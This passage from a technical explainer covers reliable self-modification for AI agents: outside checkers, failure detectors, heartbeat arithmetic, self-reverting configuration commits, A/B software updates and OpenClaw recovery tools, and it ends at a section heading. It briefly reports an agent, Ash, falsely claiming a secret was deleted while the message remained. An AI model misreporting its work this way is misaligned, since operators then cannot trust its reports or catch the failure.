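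Other checks give only a warning. McCamant and Ernst (2004), in *Early Identification of Incompatibilities in Multi-component Upgrades*, extended a technique that reports whether a planned upgrade might cause problems for a particular system. A warning can prompt an operator to look more closely, but its absence doesn't prove the upgrade is safe.

A supervisor can also set a time limit, such as five minutes, and treat new software as failed if it hasn't responded correctly by then. This avoids having to determine whether the software will ever respond, which no checker can always do. Sha's sorting program uses a timer in this way. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some Simplex monitors verify each proposed sequence of commands while the machine is running, and use a stored safe sequence if verification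 takes too long.

Before a change, an agent can test the new token and settings, confirm that a trial restoration succeeds, and check that the old token will last long enough for a rollback. These checks don't prove that the new version will behave well later, so the agent also needs a fallback.

### The gap between check and use

A precondition that was true when it was checked can become false before the change takes effect, as in the DynamoDB outage. Agents can face this time-of-check to time-of-use problem because other processes, operators and services keep acting while an agent prepares a change.

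Repeating the check just before the change shortens the gap but doesn't remove it. A better method is to make the check part of the write. Each version of a settings file gets a number, and the storage service accepts a new version only if the number hasn't changed since the writer read the file. Suppose two processes both read version 7, and one saves its changes as version 8. If the other then submits an edit based on version 7, the service rejects it, and that process has to read the file again. This works only if the service compares the numbers and writes the file as one indivisible step. If the agent compared the numbers itself and then sent the file, another process could still write in between.

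Locking prevents the conflict by making other processes wait. Sokolowski and colleagues stress that a system must reach the condition for a safe update and then maintain it until the update is complete. Most of their strategies do this by delaying new tasks on the component. Locks can also cause failures, because two updates may each wait for the other to finish. To avoid such a deadlock, one of the strategies blocks tasks on only one component at a time.

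A lock also needs a time limit, or an agent that crashes while holding it could block everyone else permanently. But an agent that pauses may resume after its lock has expired, continue as if it still held the lock, and overwrite someone else's work. Comparing version numbers at the moment of writing protects against this, so the two methods work well together.

Locks and version checks only guard against changes inside the system that enforces them. A lock on the settings file doesn't stop the issuer from revoking the new token, and the file's version number won't change if the issuer revokes it. So the agent should test the new token again immediately before cancelling the old one, although the new token could still fail just after the test.

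### Why the checker and the restorer must be outside

Simplex protects a machine only if the monitor and the simple controller keep working when the complex controller fails. Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component or the software that switches to it. He also requires the simple component to run on time. A correct restore program doesn't meet that requirement if it is waiting for a frozen agent to release a file.

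Running the two controllers as separate programs may not be enough. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the simple controller, the machine is no longer safe. Sha describes one remedy, which is to build the simple controller into a separate programmable chip that operating system faults can't affect.

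How separate the restoring program must be from the agent depends on the change. If the agent is only replacing its own code, a separate process on the same machine may be enough. If a faulty network setting affects the whole machine, that process must be able to restore the setting from a local copy. For a token change, the restoring program needs its own credential or a method that requires none.

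Another reason the checker has to be outside the agent is that an update might replace the test code, and the new version would then be testing itself. An error that breaks the agent's login could also break the login test, which might then report success. An outside checker that sends the agent a small task and looks for the result in the destination service doesn't rely on the changed code.

Engineers disagree about how much of a fallback system they must verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, some require extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while others make no assumptions about the backup controller. The program that restores an agent's token seems worth verifying, because it is small and there may be no second fallback if it fails.

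The restoring program will eventually need an update too, and its credential will expire. Adding a second program to restore the first doesn't solve this, because the second will also need updates. A more practical rule is never to change the agent and its restoring program at the same time. Operators can update the restoring program while the agent is stable, run a trial restoration, and only then allow the agent to change itself again.

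## Reporting a failure when the change has cut the channel

A restoring program can return an agent to its old settings without anyone learning that a change went wrong. If the restoration fails too, the operators have to find out through something other than the channel the change cut. Designers can add channels, but no exchange over channels that may lose messages can make both sides certain of the outcome.

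### The two generals

The limit is easiest to see in a puzzle that Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, and the enemy is in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger as he crosses the valley. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

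General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A can't know this, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but he would then have the same doubt about that message.

No number of messages is enough, and the proof works by removing the last one:

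1. Suppose the generals have a set of rules that guarantees they only ever attack together. Of all the possible nights that end in an attack, pick one on which the fewest messages arrive.
2. At least one message must arrive on that night, because otherwise B would never learn of the plan.
3. Now suppose the enemy captures the messenger who carried the last message to arrive, and any messenger after him. The general who sent that message sees exactly what he saw before, so he still attacks.
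4. The rules guarantee a joint attack, so the other general attacks as well.
5. This night also ends in an attack, but with one message fewer. That contradicts step 1, so no such rules exist.

The generals can't agree to attack even if every messenger gets through, because the sender of the last message can't be sure it arrived. Halpern and Moses explain this in terms of *common knowledge*. A joint attack requires each general to know the plan, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that he knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level.

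*Common knowledge revisited* states that if two generals stay in camp when no message gets through, any correct set of rules guarantees that neither ever attacks. An agent that waited to cancel its old token until both it and its operators were certain of the outcome would likewise never cancel it.

Reporting a failure is easier than coordinating an attack, because the operators have to learn of the failure but the agent doesn't have to know that they have. Unlike the generals' problem, the related problem of delivering a message at least once has a solution, which Dahlin describes in *CS 439*, a set of university lecture notes. The sender repeats the message until it receives an acknowledgement. If a network loses 1% of messages at random, three copies will all go missing only once in a million attempts. But repetition doesn't help when the change has cut the channel completely, because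 no copy arrives.

The operators therefore need a rule for what to infer from the absence of a message. *Common knowledge revisited* also reports that, where communication is unreliable, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. The agent and its operators therefore have to share the rule before the operation starts. For example, two generals with good clocks can attack together without sending a messenger if they agreed before parting to attack on Tuesday at dawn.

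Operators should treat silence after a change as failure. If they treated it as success, they would miss any failure that stopped the agent from reporting, such as a new token that doesn't work. Treating silence as failure causes a false alarm whenever a report of success gets lost, so the response to silence has to be harmless if the change worked. Sending someone to look at the agent meets that condition, but wiping the machine and reinstalling everything does not.

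### Telling a dead system from a slow one

The operators also need to decide how long to wait. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies systems with no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation can take. In such a system, an observer can't tell whether a process has crashed or is only "very slow", because a reply could still arrive however long the observer has waited.

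Chandra and Toueg accept that the observer will make mistakes and ask which ones are tolerable. A *failure detector* keeps a list of the processes it suspects of having crashed, and can later remove a process from the list. *Completeness* requires the detector to eventually suspect every process that has crashed. *Accuracy* limits its false suspicions. The strictest version forbids suspecting any process that is still running. A much weaker version requires only that, from some point on, at least one working process is never suspected.

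A detector can easily be complete by permanently suspecting everything, or perfectly accurate by never suspecting anything, but it is useless in either case.

Most real failure detectors use a time limit. Each process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive, and the observer suspects any process whose message is late. If the message then arrives, the observer drops the suspicion and allows that process more time in future. This can't work if delays may grow without limit, but Chandra and Toueg expect it to stabilize in many practical systems.

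An agent may not have time for the longer wait. If the supervisor in the earlier token example learned to wait 10 minutes instead of 5, the old token would need more than 30 minutes left at the start, instead of more than 25.

AI agents are awkward to monitor because their normal pace varies widely. An agent may produce nothing for twenty minutes while it waits for a long test to finish. Having a small separate routine send the heartbeat keeps a busy agent from being mistaken for a failed one, but the routine may continue after the agent has stopped working. Chandra and Toueg's definition of completeness also covers only crashes, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is still running with a bad token.

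Two signals would be more informative than one. The first could show that the process is running, and the agent could send the second only after reading a test file with its current token. If only the second stops, the fault is probably in the agent's access. The first signal would need its own credential, because otherwise a bad token would stop both.

A false suspicion can do damage if the observer responds by starting a replacement. Gray told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, about two computers that share a job and lose the phone line between them. Each treats the other as down and carries on alone, so both may pay out the same $10. He said a reliable system needs at least three machines. Similarly, two agents working from one task list could both make the same change.

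Chandra and Toueg describe an unusual solution from a system called Isis. If Isis wrongly suspects that a process has crashed, it forces the process to crash, which makes the suspicion true. A supervisor can do something similar by making sure the old agent has stopped before starting a new one. If it can't reach the old agent's machine, it could ask the issuer to cancel that agent's token.

### A heartbeat every thirty seconds

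The trade-off between speed and false alarms is simple to calculate if messages go missing independently. Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, the network loses 1% of them, and an observer raises an alarm after three misses in a row. The agent sends 1,051,200 heartbeats a year, and the chance that any particular three in a row go missing is

$$0.01^3=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The observer can therefore expect about one false alarm a year.

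| Misses before an alarm | False alarms expected | Time to notice a real crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 105 a year | 30 to 60 seconds |
| 3 | About 1 a year | 60 to 90 seconds |
| 4 | About 1 in 95 years | 90 to 120 seconds |

Requiring one more miss before raising an alarm adds 30 seconds and removes 99% of the false alarms, which is usually worthwhile. This matters more with many agents. If three misses triggered an alarm, a company with 1,000 agents would get nearly three false alarms a day, and its staff might start to ignore them.

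How much to trust an alarm also depends on how often the agent really fails. If it fails once a year, about half of the alarms raised after three missed heartbeats are false. An alarm during a risky change is much stronger evidence of a failure. A 25-minute operation covers 50 heartbeats, so the chance of a false alarm during it is about 1 in 20,000. If 1 change in 100 silences the agent, an alarm during the change is about 200 times more likely to be real than false. The observer needs to know about any planned restart, because a restart also interrupts the heartbeat.

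The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that heartbeats are lost independently. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats, but in five-minute outages. One per cent of a year is 5,256 minutes, or about 1,050 outages. Each outage loses ten consecutive heartbeats and triggers an alarm, so the observer gets about 1,050 false alarms a year instead of one. Waiting for a fourth miss would make no difference. To avoid these alarms, the observer would have to wait for eleven misses, which takes at least five minutes.

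*A computer scientist looks at game theory* says that in the situations the two generals puzzle represents, the probability of losing a message is often hard to determine. It seems safer to base the time limit on how long real gaps in communication last than to calculate it by multiplying an average loss rate.

A shared fault can also silence many agents at once. If heartbeats from 200 agents stop in the same minute, the likely cause is the network or the observer's own connection, and a second observer on another network could help show which. A fault that also cuts the path from the observer to the staff is more dangerous, because then nobody receives an alarm. As a precaution, the observer can send the staff a short test message every day, so that they notice if the messages stop.

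### Messages to prepare before the change

An agent's most useful report is the one it sends before changing its token, while its channel still works. The agent can tell an outside observer what it is about to do, when it should finish, and whom to alert if no confirmation arrives. The observer can then detect a failure without another message from the agent, whether the cause is a bad token, a crash, a frozen process or a power cut.

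The announcement may get lost, so the agent should wait for an acknowledgement before starting. The acknowledgement may get lost too (the generals' problem), but that only causes a false alarm at the deadline, because the agent doesn't start without it. The deadline should also leave operators time to help. If the old token expires in 30 minutes, an alarm after 10 minutes gives them 20 minutes in which it still works, whereas an alarm after 29 leaves only one.

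A deadline misses any fault that appears after the agent has reported success. It also fails if the observer is down when the deadline passes or has to send its alert through the service that the agent is locked out of.

A restart record addresses a different problem, which is that a process usually loses any unsent message when it restarts. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Restart Resume*, a set of add-on instructions for OpenClaw agents, forbids an agent to restart its gateway until it has created a callback, a saved job that will check the gateway afterwards and reply in the original conversation. If the agent can't create the callback, it must tell the user and leave the gateway running. The record holds only what the reply needs, such as the chat service and thread, and no secrets or message text.

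ClawHub's *Resume After Gateway Restart* has the agent warn the user first and schedule the restart for about 15 seconds later, because an immediate restart could kill the process before it sends the warning. The agent also schedules a short message saying it is back, and a second job that reads its notes and continues the task.

A restart record survives a planned restart and the loss of everything in memory, but it doesn't help if no new process starts, or if the new process can't read the record or send a message. In *OpenClaw Restart Resume*, the callback is supposed to record the failure if the gateway never returns, but that works only if something other than the gateway runs the callback. An outside deadline covers this case, so an agent should have both a restart record and an outside deadline.

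### Messages from outside the agent

A supervisor can send the report in the agent's place and include details that a missing heartbeat can't, such as the error code, the last lines of the log and whether the restoration worked. This suits crashes, freezes and bad settings that affect only the agent. The supervisor should report every restart, including successful ones, because otherwise a fault that makes the agent restart twenty times a day could go unnoticed.

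A supervisor on the same machine will fail along with the agent if the machine loses power or its network connection. It may also check too little to detect a failure. Moto's gateway kept running for almost eight hours while its connections failed, so a supervisor that checked only whether the process existed would have reported nothing.

The supervisor, and preferably the agent too, needs an out-of-band channel with its own credential that can only send alerts. This channel still works when the main channel's token is bad or has been revoked, or when the service that issued the token is down. A fault that affects both channels can still block the alert, and such faults can be hard to predict. During Facebook's 2021 outage, its out-of-band network also failed, for reasons the company did not explain.

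On 28 February 2017, Amazon discovered that its public status page had a dependency of this kind. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2017) explains that an employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from S3, the company's storage service. At 9:37 am Pacific time, the employee entered one part of the command incorrectly and removed more than intended. Two central parts of S3 then needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 was working normally again at 1:54 pm.

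AWS reports the condition of each service on its status page, but the program that staff use to edit the page depended on S3. For the first two hours, until 11:37 am, they could not change the status of any individual service. They could still put text in a banner on the page and posted updates on Twitter. Fortune (2017) quoted a statement on the page that day that Amazon was "actively working on remediating the issue".

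The page therefore stayed up with out-of-date entries. This can be worse than a page that doesn't load, because a customer or program that read only one service's entry would have had no sign that it was out of date. An agent's status display should show when it last received an update and mark old entries as unknown.

AWS responded by running the editing program in several regions. That should protect the program if one region fails, but not if something all the regions share is faulty, such as a new version of the program. Twitter worked during the outage, but it reached only the customers who thought to look there. An agent's operators similarly need to agree in advance where emergency alerts will appear. They should also send routine heartbeats through the emergency channel, or they may not discover that its credential has expired until they need it.

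### Messages at the last moment and afterwards

Some modems and other network devices store enough energy to send one short message, called a dying gasp, after the power fails. The message lets an observer distinguish a power cut from a crash, which matters because going back to the old settings won't restore power. But it gets through only if the equipment between the device and the observer still has power. The device also has little or no time to wait for an acknowledgement and try again.

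When the operating system asks a program to stop, the program can send a final message before it exits. It can't do this if the system kills it outright or the whole machine freezes. An agent with a bad token also needs a way to send the message without that token.

If no message can get out, the agent can save its reports and deliver them when the connection returns. This works for temporary outages of any length and preserves details that a missing heartbeat can't provide, such as which step failed. It can't be the only method, because the reports arrive only after the agent regains access, which may never happen. A rollback that restores the whole disk to an earlier state can also destroy the reports, so the agent should keep them somewhere the rollback doesn't touch.

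Saved reports need a time and a unique number. Without the time, operators who receive a warning at 2 pm may start repairing a fault that ended at 9 am. The number lets the receiver recognise duplicates, since the agent will send a report again if the acknowledgement is lost. Similarly, if an issuer creates a new token but its reply is lost, the agent can't tell whether the token was created.

The agent also has to decide when to stop trying to report the failure. *Heartbeat* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 1997) proves that when messages can be lost and processes can crash, a sender that eventually stops sending can't communicate reliably without a failure detector. The sender can't tell whether the receiver has crashed or the messages were lost, so it risks either giving up on a live receiver or sending to a crashed one forever.

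ClawHub's instructions in *OpenClaw Restart Resume* call for limiting the number of attempts after a failed restart and saving a note. A limit makes sense for restarts, since each attempt can do further damage. But it seems better to keep trying to send a short failure report indefinitely, at increasing intervals, because one attempt an hour uses almost no resources.

### Checking a report of success

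A report of success needs more checking than a report of failure, because people stop looking for a problem once they believe the change worked. A false report of failure wastes somebody's time, but a false report of success may lead the operators to cancel the deadline, delete the backup or let the old token expire. The agent Ash made a false report of success when it said a secret had been deleted, although the message was still in the mailbox.

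The usual evidence that a change worked is that the command finished without an error, but this shows only that the system accepted the command, not that the change had the effect the operator wanted. *OpenClaw Restart Resume* lists confusing the two among its common mistakes and allows an agent to claim success only on the basis of fresh checks.

In *Resume After Gateway Restart*, the message that the agent is back is weak evidence that the restart happened, for a similar reason. The agent schedules the message before the restart, so if the restart doesn't happen, the old gateway is still running and will presumably deliver it on time. Comparing the current process's start time with the time of the restart request would show whether the gateway had restarted.

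A safer method is to have an outside observer give the agent a new small task each time. For example, the observer could ask the agent to save a random number in a test project on the hosting service, then read the project from the observer's own account. Finding the number there rules out both an old result and a false report from the agent. The observer should also check the service's records to confirm that the agent used the new token, because the old one may still be valid.

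That test covers only one of the token's three uses. The observer also has to see the agent download a copy of its settings, and has to receive an alert from the agent. One successful check may not be enough, because a fault can be intermittent. Cloudflare's network alternated between working and failing every few minutes in November 2025. Even repeated checks can miss a problem with a permission that the agent uses only once a month.

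Once the checks pass, the observer can approve cancelling the old token. If the approval gets lost, the agent should keep the old token, because an unnecessary token is a smaller problem than a lockout.

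## Configuration and software changes that undo themselves

Network engineers use trial changes, which restore the old settings at a deadline unless someone confirms the new ones. An engineer who edits a distant router over the network can easily cut his own connection to it. If the edit was a trial change, the router restores the old settings, and nobody has to travel there to repair it. An agent should likewise keep its old token until the new one is confirmed.

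### Three kinds of trial change

Juniper Networks' *Commit the Configuration* describes a self-reverting configuration change in Junos, the operating system of the company's routers. The engineer edits a draft and enters "commit confirmed". The router checks the draft's syntax, saves the current settings, switches to the new ones and starts a ten-minute timer. If everything works, the engineer enters "commit" before the timer runs out to keep the change. Otherwise the router restores the old settings and notifies everyone who is logged in. The syntax check alone would not prevent a lockout, because a rule that blocks the engineer's own address can have valid syntax.

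NETCONF is a standard protocol that programs use to configure network equipment. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, defines an optional "confirmed commit" that works in much the same way. The "netplan try" command in Netplan, Ubuntu's network configuration tool, does something similar for a single computer. Netplan's manual recommends the command for remote systems, where a mistake could permanently lock out the administrator.

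| | Default deadline | What holds the timer | If the session drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junos "commit confirmed" | 10 minutes | The router | The timer keeps running, and the engineer can log in again to confirm |
| NETCONF confirmed commit | 10 minutes | The device | The device restores the old settings at once, unless the client asked it to wait |
| "netplan try" | 2 minutes | The command itself | The command should restore the old settings at the deadline, if it is still running |

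A short deadline can undo good changes because, according to Netplan, some networks take over a minute to settle. A long deadline prolongs the outage if the change was bad. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives an allowed range of one second to 4,294,967,295 seconds, and that maximum, about 136 years, is too long to limit an outage.

During a trial, NETCONF restores the old settings as soon as the session ends, so an unrelated network fault can undo the change. This also rules out changes that are bound to end the session, such as giving the device a new address. For these, the client can mark the trial as persistent and give it an identifier. The device then keeps the new settings when the session ends, and any session that presents the identifier can confirm them. Kent (2019) explains in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a reply on the standard's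 mailing list, that only an expired timer or an explicit cancellation can abort a persistent trial.

The standard originally required the device to restore the old settings after any reboot during a trial. A correction in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2019) lets the device continue a persistent trial instead. This is useful for a change that needs a reboot, but the device has to store the trial's deadline where a reboot won't erase it.

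"Netplan try" is weaker here because the same command prompts for confirmation and runs the countdown. It applies the new settings, waits for confirmation, and restores the old settings if none arrives (Trudel-Lapierre, 2018, *try_command.py*). A power cut during the wait would end the countdown, and the computer would probably start again on the unconfirmed settings, since they are already on its disk. The code also has no handler for the signal that Linux sends to programs when a login session closes, so closing the window during a trial might kill the command before it could restore the old settings. If an agent restarts itself, a supervisor should run the timer, because otherwise the restart will end the countdown too.

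Confirmation does not always make a change permanent. Some NETCONF devices keep separate startup settings, and the client has to copy the confirmed settings there. If an agent skipped this step, its change would be lost at the next reboot.

### Confirming over the changed path

Confirming a change also tests whether the user still has access. Launchpad's *'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, the request to add the command to Ubuntu, gives this as the reason for the prompt. Answering the prompt over the network shows that the network still works. Answering from a keyboard plugged into the machine doesn't show this, and neither does a script that always confirms after five minutes.

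A response over an existing connection doesn't show that new connections will work, because many firewalls apply a changed rule only to new ones. An engineer could confirm the change from his open session, log out, and find that he can't log back in. He should therefore open a second connection before he confirms. NETCONF normally accepts the confirmation only from the session that made the change, so he would test with the second connection and confirm on the first, or make the trial persistent so that another session can confirm it.

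A program can confirm a change if it runs a real test first. Juniper Networks' *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* describes a central manager that uses trial changes by default on every device that supports them. After sending a change, the manager contacts the device to verify the change, and confirms it only if this succeeds. If a device loses contact and rolls back before it reconnects, someone has to log in to check which settings it is using.

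According to Palo Alto Networks' *Enable Automated Commit Recovery*, each of the company's firewalls tests its own connection to the central manager after every change and restores its previous settings if the test fails. It repeats the test every 60 minutes, which can reveal faults that appear later. By default the firewall makes one attempt to connect, but the company recommends five for newly installed firewalls that configure themselves, because a single failed attempt can undo a good first configuration. The test also fails when the manager is switched off, so an outage there could cause many firewalls to undo good changes.

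A fallback has to be working before any change that might require it. The company tells administrators to turn on this recovery feature separately from other changes, because the firewall can't restore its settings automatically if the feature is turned on together with a change that breaks the connection.

When an outside observer sets an agent a small task, a new process should log in from scratch to do it. The old process could do the task over a connection it already had open, even if the agent would be locked out at its next login.

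### When the undo goes wrong

The most ordinary problem is that people forget to confirm a change. In *junos config commit question*, DeLong (2022) replies to a network operator who uses an egg timer as a reminder and complains that Junos beeps only after it has undone the work, when a warning a minute earlier would have saved it. DeLong points out that the lost changes are easy to recover, and Junos keeps up to 49 earlier configurations. The problem may be worse for an agent that works overnight, because every change that needs a person's confirmation will undo itself before morning.

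If two NETCONF clients edit the same settings, restoring the state from before one client's trial may also erase what the other added during it. Enns strongly recommends locking the settings before starting a trial, but other clients must then wait up to ten minutes to change them.

Sometimes the return itself fails. Launchpad's *Try does not recover network* is a bug report from a user who removed an address from a server's settings, ran "netplan try" and lost the connection. It should have come back after two minutes but did not. Developers found two separate bugs, each affecting a different program that Netplan can use to control the network:

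- One program reads settings files only if they belong to a particular system group. Netplan's backup did not preserve the files' ownership, so the program ignored the restored files.
- The other program regenerates its settings when it restarts. Netplan restarted it as part of the return, and it rebuilt its settings from the new, unconfirmed file.

The second bug resembles the OpenClaw session that wrote a bad entry back into its settings file after a repair. Netplan's fix blocks the regeneration while a marker file shows that a trial is under way. If the command leaves the marker behind, a later change will fail until someone deletes the marker, but the error message includes instructions for doing so. The developers' test is a good model for anyone who relies on a trial change. It makes a harmless change, lets a three-second deadline expire, and checks that the old address has returned.

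Netplan's manual still mentions known bugs and advises users to verify that the previous configuration was restored. The command also does not try custom settings for devices that combine several network connections, because these are hard to reverse. It stops before applying them and tells the user to review them and apply them directly. This precaution is useful, but it leaves the changes that are hardest to repair unprotected.

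### Two copies of the software

A computer can restore a settings file in a moment, but replacing an operating system takes minutes, and a power cut halfway through could leave no complete version. Many devices therefore have two storage areas, called slots. One holds the running version and the other is idle. A typical update works as follows:

1. The updater writes the new version to the idle slot while the old version keeps running.
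2. It checks a digital signature, which shows who made the new version, and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data does.
3. It marks the new slot as the next to start and sets a boot counter, for example to three.
4. The device restarts. The bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, subtracts one from the counter and then starts the new version.
5. The new version runs its health checks. If they pass, it marks its slot as successful, and the bootloader stops counting.
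6. If the counter runs out before that happens, the bootloader goes back to the old slot.

The bootloader has to lower the count of remaining attempts before it starts the new version, because a version that crashes immediately can't record its own failure. Allowing several attempts keeps one badly timed power cut from undoing a good update.

The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes Android's version, which the project now calls "legacy". According to an unofficial guide, aospbooks' *OTA updates*, Android 11 and later can save space by keeping one physical copy plus a snapshot of the changed blocks.

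Android can test part of the new version before restarting by running a program from the idle slot inside the old system. If the program returns an error, the update fails. After the restart, another program checks that the new system's data is intact, then marks the slot as successful. The check runs before most of Android starts, because services that were already running might make changes that the old version could not undo.

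The mark means only that the data is intact and the phone has started far enough to check it. The Android project defines a successful slot as one that should be able to boot, run and update itself. When a phone begins its next update, it marks the current slot as successful even if the screen interface keeps crashing, because the update is about to overwrite the other slot and the bootloader must not return there. The project reasons that a phone that can still install software can still be repaired. An agent's health check should give the same priority to downloading a repair, since an agent that can do its daily work but can't receive a fix can't be repaired when the next fault occurs.

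Android's updater reports success or failure to the maker's servers when it finishes writing the new version, before the phone restarts. If the new version then fails to start, the phone returns to the old one without involving the updater. The updater can notify the user of this, but Google's updater typically doesn't, so a user who never looks at the version number might not notice. If the phone kept a record of the restart, the old version could report that the phone had returned to it.

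Smaller devices, such as sensors, often use simpler bootloaders. MCUboot, an open-source one described in its *Bootloader* document, normally runs programs only from the primary slot, so it installs an update by swapping the contents of the two slots. The first swap is a test, and MCUboot swaps the old program back at the next restart unless the new one has marked itself "OK", ideally after testing itself. In this mode the new program gets only one attempt, so if the battery dies during the self-test, MCUboot will undo a good update.

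MCUboot has to survive a restart in the middle of a swap, so it records its progress in the device's memory. It also offers a simpler mode that overwrites the old program, but the device then can't go back to it. Swapping also wears out the memory. In one of MCUboot's examples, a device whose memory tolerates 10,000 erasures can install about 267 updates before exceeding that limit, or about 1,067 with a larger work area. An update that fails its test needs a second swap to undo the first, so it would cause twice as much wear.

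### The hardware watchdog

MCUboot returns to the old program only when the device restarts. A crash usually causes a restart, but a freeze may not, and the device could then stay frozen until somebody unplugs it. A hardware watchdog solves this because its timer is a separate circuit, which keeps counting when the program freezes and then restarts the device. After the restart, MCUboot finds no "OK" mark and restores the old program.

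The bootloader should start the watchdog before the new program runs, because the program might freeze before it could start the watchdog itself. If a small background routine resets the countdown, the watchdog may not trigger when the main program is stuck, just as a heartbeat can continue after an agent has stopped working. It is better to reset the countdown only after the main program has completed a round of useful work.

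A watchdog only restarts the device. Without a boot counter or similar record, the device would start the same broken program again, as the computers with the faulty CrowdStrike file did. A watchdog can also restart the device too early. If a new version needs ten minutes to convert stored data on its first run and the watchdog allows only one, each restart will interrupt the conversion.

### Protection, detection and recovery

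The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the wider duties in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), also known as SP 800-193. It covers the firmware that a computer needs to start and run, along with the critical data, such as settings, that the firmware depends on. There are three duties:

- Protection means preventing unauthorized changes, for example by accepting only updates with a valid signature.
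- Detection means noticing when code or critical data has become corrupt or has changed without authorization.
- Recovery means restoring the code and data to a sound state, either automatically or when an authorized person requests it.

Each duty relies on a small trusted component that the rest of the firmware must not be able to alter. A two-slot update with signatures and a hash check at every start covers much of this for the operating system.

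NIST is mainly concerned with attackers who try to disable a computer permanently. A faulty release from the real manufacturer will pass both protection and detection, because its signature is valid and its data is intact. The health check then has to catch the mistake, so a designer who follows the guidelines still has to decide what counts as healthy.

### Hard cases

A health check can pass on a broken system. The usual answer is to test real work from start to finish and to lengthen the trial so that slower faults have time to appear. But realistic tests depend on more things outside the device, and a failure in any of them can make the device undo a good change. A longer trial also keeps the old version in the second slot, so the device can't use that slot for another update, such as a security fix, until the trial ends.

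Changed data is harder to undo than changed software, because the two slots hold separate copies of the software but usually share the user's files. If the new version converts an agent's memory to a new format on Monday, the old version may not be able to read it on Wednesday. One solution is to copy the data before the update and restore it with the old software, but this takes space and loses everything the agent learned since Monday. Another is to spread the change over two releases. The first can read both formats but keeps writing the old one. The second, released after the first has proved reliable, starts writing the new format. The agent can then safely go back from the second release to the first, but no further. Developers have to maintain code for both formats for a while, and users have to install the releases in order.

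Android has the reverse problem with the program it runs before restarting, because the old system must be able to read the new version's files. The Android project suggests putting the program in a small separate area that keeps the old format. Otherwise, a phone might have to install an intermediate version first.

A restored agent can't undo some effects outside the system, such as a sent email, a payment or an issuer's cancellation of a token. The safest approach is to queue such actions until the trial has succeeded. This delays real work and leaves the most dangerous step untested, since an agent that queues its emails doesn't find out during the trial whether it can send them. A message to the agent's own address would test this. If an action can't wait, the agent can prepare a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, but a second email may not help a customer who has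 already acted on a wrong one.

Rollback protection creates a conflict between recovery and security. It usually relies on the stored minimum that Joyner and colleagues describe, and MCUboot's image format includes a security counter field that can serve this purpose. The minimum can make a device refuse its only working version, so the device should raise it only after confirming that the new version works.

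Until then an attacker may be able to bring the vulnerability back. Someone with access to the power switch could interrupt every attempt to start the new version until the counter ran out, and the bootloader would then restore the old one. A short trial leaves less time for this attack but also less time for the health checks. Once the minimum has risen, fixing a fault that appears later requires a new release, perhaps the old code with the vulnerability fixed and a higher security number, and the device must still be able to download it.

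### Recovery tools for AI agents

Users of OpenClaw have built both kinds of protection for their agents. Implexa's *OpenClaw Emergency Config Rollback* lets the user make a change on trial. The user asks the agent to save a snapshot of its settings and start a timer, say for 30 minutes, and then makes the change. If the user doesn't tell the agent "accept changes" in time, a script restores the snapshot and restarts the gateway. Confirming in the usual way, by chat message, is a good test of the change because the message has to pass through the chat service, the gateway and the language model.

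The script stores the deadline on disk as a fixed date and time, so a restart doesn't extend it. Restarting the gateway may stop the countdown, so OpenClaw runs a routine each time the gateway starts. If the deadline has passed, the routine restores the snapshot immediately. Otherwise, it starts a new countdown for the remaining time.

The tool needs no outside supervisor, which Implexa presents as an advantage. But if the new settings stop the gateway before it reaches the startup routine, and the restart has already killed the rescue timer, nothing can restore the snapshot. According to the instructions, a common command for stopping every process with "openclaw" in its name also stops the timer, because the timer's location contains that word. A supervisor outside OpenClaw that restarts the timer would be safer.

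The snapshot leaves out the agent's stored credentials, so restoring it can't repair a bad credential. This also avoids restoring a leaked key, though the snapshot does include the main settings file, which can contain a token. For testing, Implexa recommends settings that are valid but wrong, such as a dummy token, because OpenClaw already recovers from a file it can't parse. The test uses a two-minute timer and cuts the user off from the agent, so the user needs another way into the machine in case the test fails.

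The second tool does not need anyone to confirm the change. feralghost (2026), in *How I Caused 10 Hours of AI Agent Downtime*, describes setting an agent's model name to a newer model before going to bed. The installed software did not support the new model, so every request failed for ten hours without an alert. feralghost then wrote a watcher that checks the gateway's health every 30 seconds. After three failures within three minutes, the watcher restores the last good settings, restarts the gateway and sends an alert.

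This watcher saves a new backup only after the agent has run on the changed settings and passed its checks, so the backup is a last-known-good copy, at least by the standard of those checks. Most backup tools copy the settings before a change, whether or not those settings work.

That standard may be too low to catch the failure that prompted the tool. The watcher checks for a normal response from the gateway's health address, which the gateway can return even while every request to the model fails. In that case, after about three successful checks, the watcher would save the unsupported model name as the new good copy, replacing the only version that worked. Sending the model a short question and waiting for the answer would have caught the error and required only a few requests. Keeping several older backups would also help, because a fault that takes an hour to appear will pass a 90-second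 test.

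## Replacing a credential without losing access

An agent can't revive a token that the issuer has cancelled, so it's safest to keep the old credential valid until the new one passes a test. The agent creates the new credential, saves it next to the old one, tests it with a real action, switches to it, and only then revokes the old one.

### Four steps and three labels

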